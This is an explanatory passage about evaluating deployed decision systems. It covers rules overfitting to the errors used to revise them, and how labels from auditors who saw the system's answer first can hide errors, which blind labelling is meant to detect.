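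For the deployed version, the developers turned the rules into ordinary program code, which they kept revising over 22 days. On 1,462 cases not used in the revisions, the code was right 77.3% of the time. Approving every appeal would have been right 76.6% of the time, a difference of only about ten cases, though the rules did catch 29% of the appeals that deserved rejection. Between two versions, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.8% on a recent week of cases whose errors had prompted some of the later changes, but only from 77.0% to 77.3% on the separate cases. Rules, like a model's weights, can overfit to the errors used to revise them.

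Skipping the tests on old cases was risky. When a practitioner replaced the 62 rules with four simpler ones without using the error-based method, accuracy fell to 66.8%. The refined rules averaged 78.9% on the same cases.

### When the labels contain the model's own mistakes

The logistics company's auditors saw the system's answer before giving their own. Zha and colleagues consider this their method's most important caveat, because it may have inflated the measured accuracy by an unknown amount. Airbnb's agents also saw suggested replies first, and SAP's coders correct predictions instead of labelling comments from scratch.

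Labels like these can hide a model's errors from every later test. Suppose the authority sees the model's answers to the 600 flagged inputs, accepts 150 of the 300 wrong ones and labels everything else correctly. The table shows how three models would score against those labels.

| | Score against the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 75% | 50% |
| A model that makes no mistakes | 75% | 100% |
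| A model that reproduces the labels exactly | 100% | 75% |

A perfect new model would look no better than the current one, so a check before release would give the operator no reason to adopt it. A model that had learned to repeat 150 of the old mistakes would get the best score. The monitor's precision would also appear to be 25% instead of 50%.

The risk grows if the operator reduces review because people agree with the system. Zha and colleagues suggest that high-confidence cases could gradually bypass the auditors. But in a test on 139 cases, the deployed program reported high confidence in 64% of its wrong decisions and 70% of its correct ones. If auditors tend to follow the system, their agreement would not reveal how poorly its confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones.

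Zha and colleagues recommend collecting some labels from auditors who have not seen the system's answer. In the 600-input example, the operator could hide the model's answer for a random 60 inputs a day. The authority's labels would disagree with about half of those predictions, compared with a quarter of the rest, and a gap that large would usually be clear after one day. The operator could then use only the labels given without the model's answer to test new models, calibrate scores and set thresholds.
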